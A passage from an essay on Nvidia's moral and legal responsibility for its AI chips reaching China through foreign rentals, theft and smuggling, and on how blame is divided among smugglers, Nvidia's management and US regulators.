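A Chinese laboratory that lawfully rents chips abroad is a different problem, because nobody lies and no chip moves. BIS stated in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nvidia would have lost a great deal of money by refusing to supply data centres with such customers, since the 36,000 Blackwell chips reportedly installed for ByteDance in Malaysia would cost over $1 billion. The laboratory could then have rented a rival's chips. Only the government could stop these rentals for every supplier at once, and it had to do little more than write a rule, but it did not do so until November 2026. Since then, data centres have been best placed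 to comply, because they know their customers, and Nvidia is responsible for what it knows about those customers when it sells the chips.

Finally, suppose thieves break into a distributor's warehouse and ship the servers to China. The company that runs the warehouse can prevent this most cheaply, with guards, alarms and locks. Nvidia has broken no law and had no reason to suspect anyone. It can give the police the servers' serial numbers and refuse to repair the stolen machines. It could do more with a kill switch, but that would put honest customers at risk, and better locks would solve the problem without doing so.

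The theft also shows a gap in the critics' argument. Hardly anyone would hold Nvidia responsible for it, even though Nvidia profited from the original sale, may profit again when the distributor replaces the stock, and could foresee that thieves would want valuable chips. Profit and foresight create a duty only for a company that can do something useful at a reasonable cost, so the argument depends on its first premise.

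### Blame

The smugglers deserve most of the blame for smuggling, but others can share it. Nvidia's share depends on what its people knew and could have done at the time. BIS can combine what six employees knew and fine the company, but if each of them knew only one fact that seemed harmless, none of them did anything very wrong. The fault then lies with Nvidia's senior management, which was supposed to bring those facts together.

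Huang says he was devoted to engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". It is believable that he knew little about smugglers' methods, but much less believable that he did not understand the rules, since Nvidia had by then designed three chips to fit under American limits on sales to China. A company that studied the controls that closely could also have studied how people were getting round them.

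The Commerce Department shares the blame if it had evidence against Megaspeed and failed to act on it. That would not reduce Nvidia's share much, because Nvidia could have stopped selling to Megaspeed without waiting for the department, as it eventually did.
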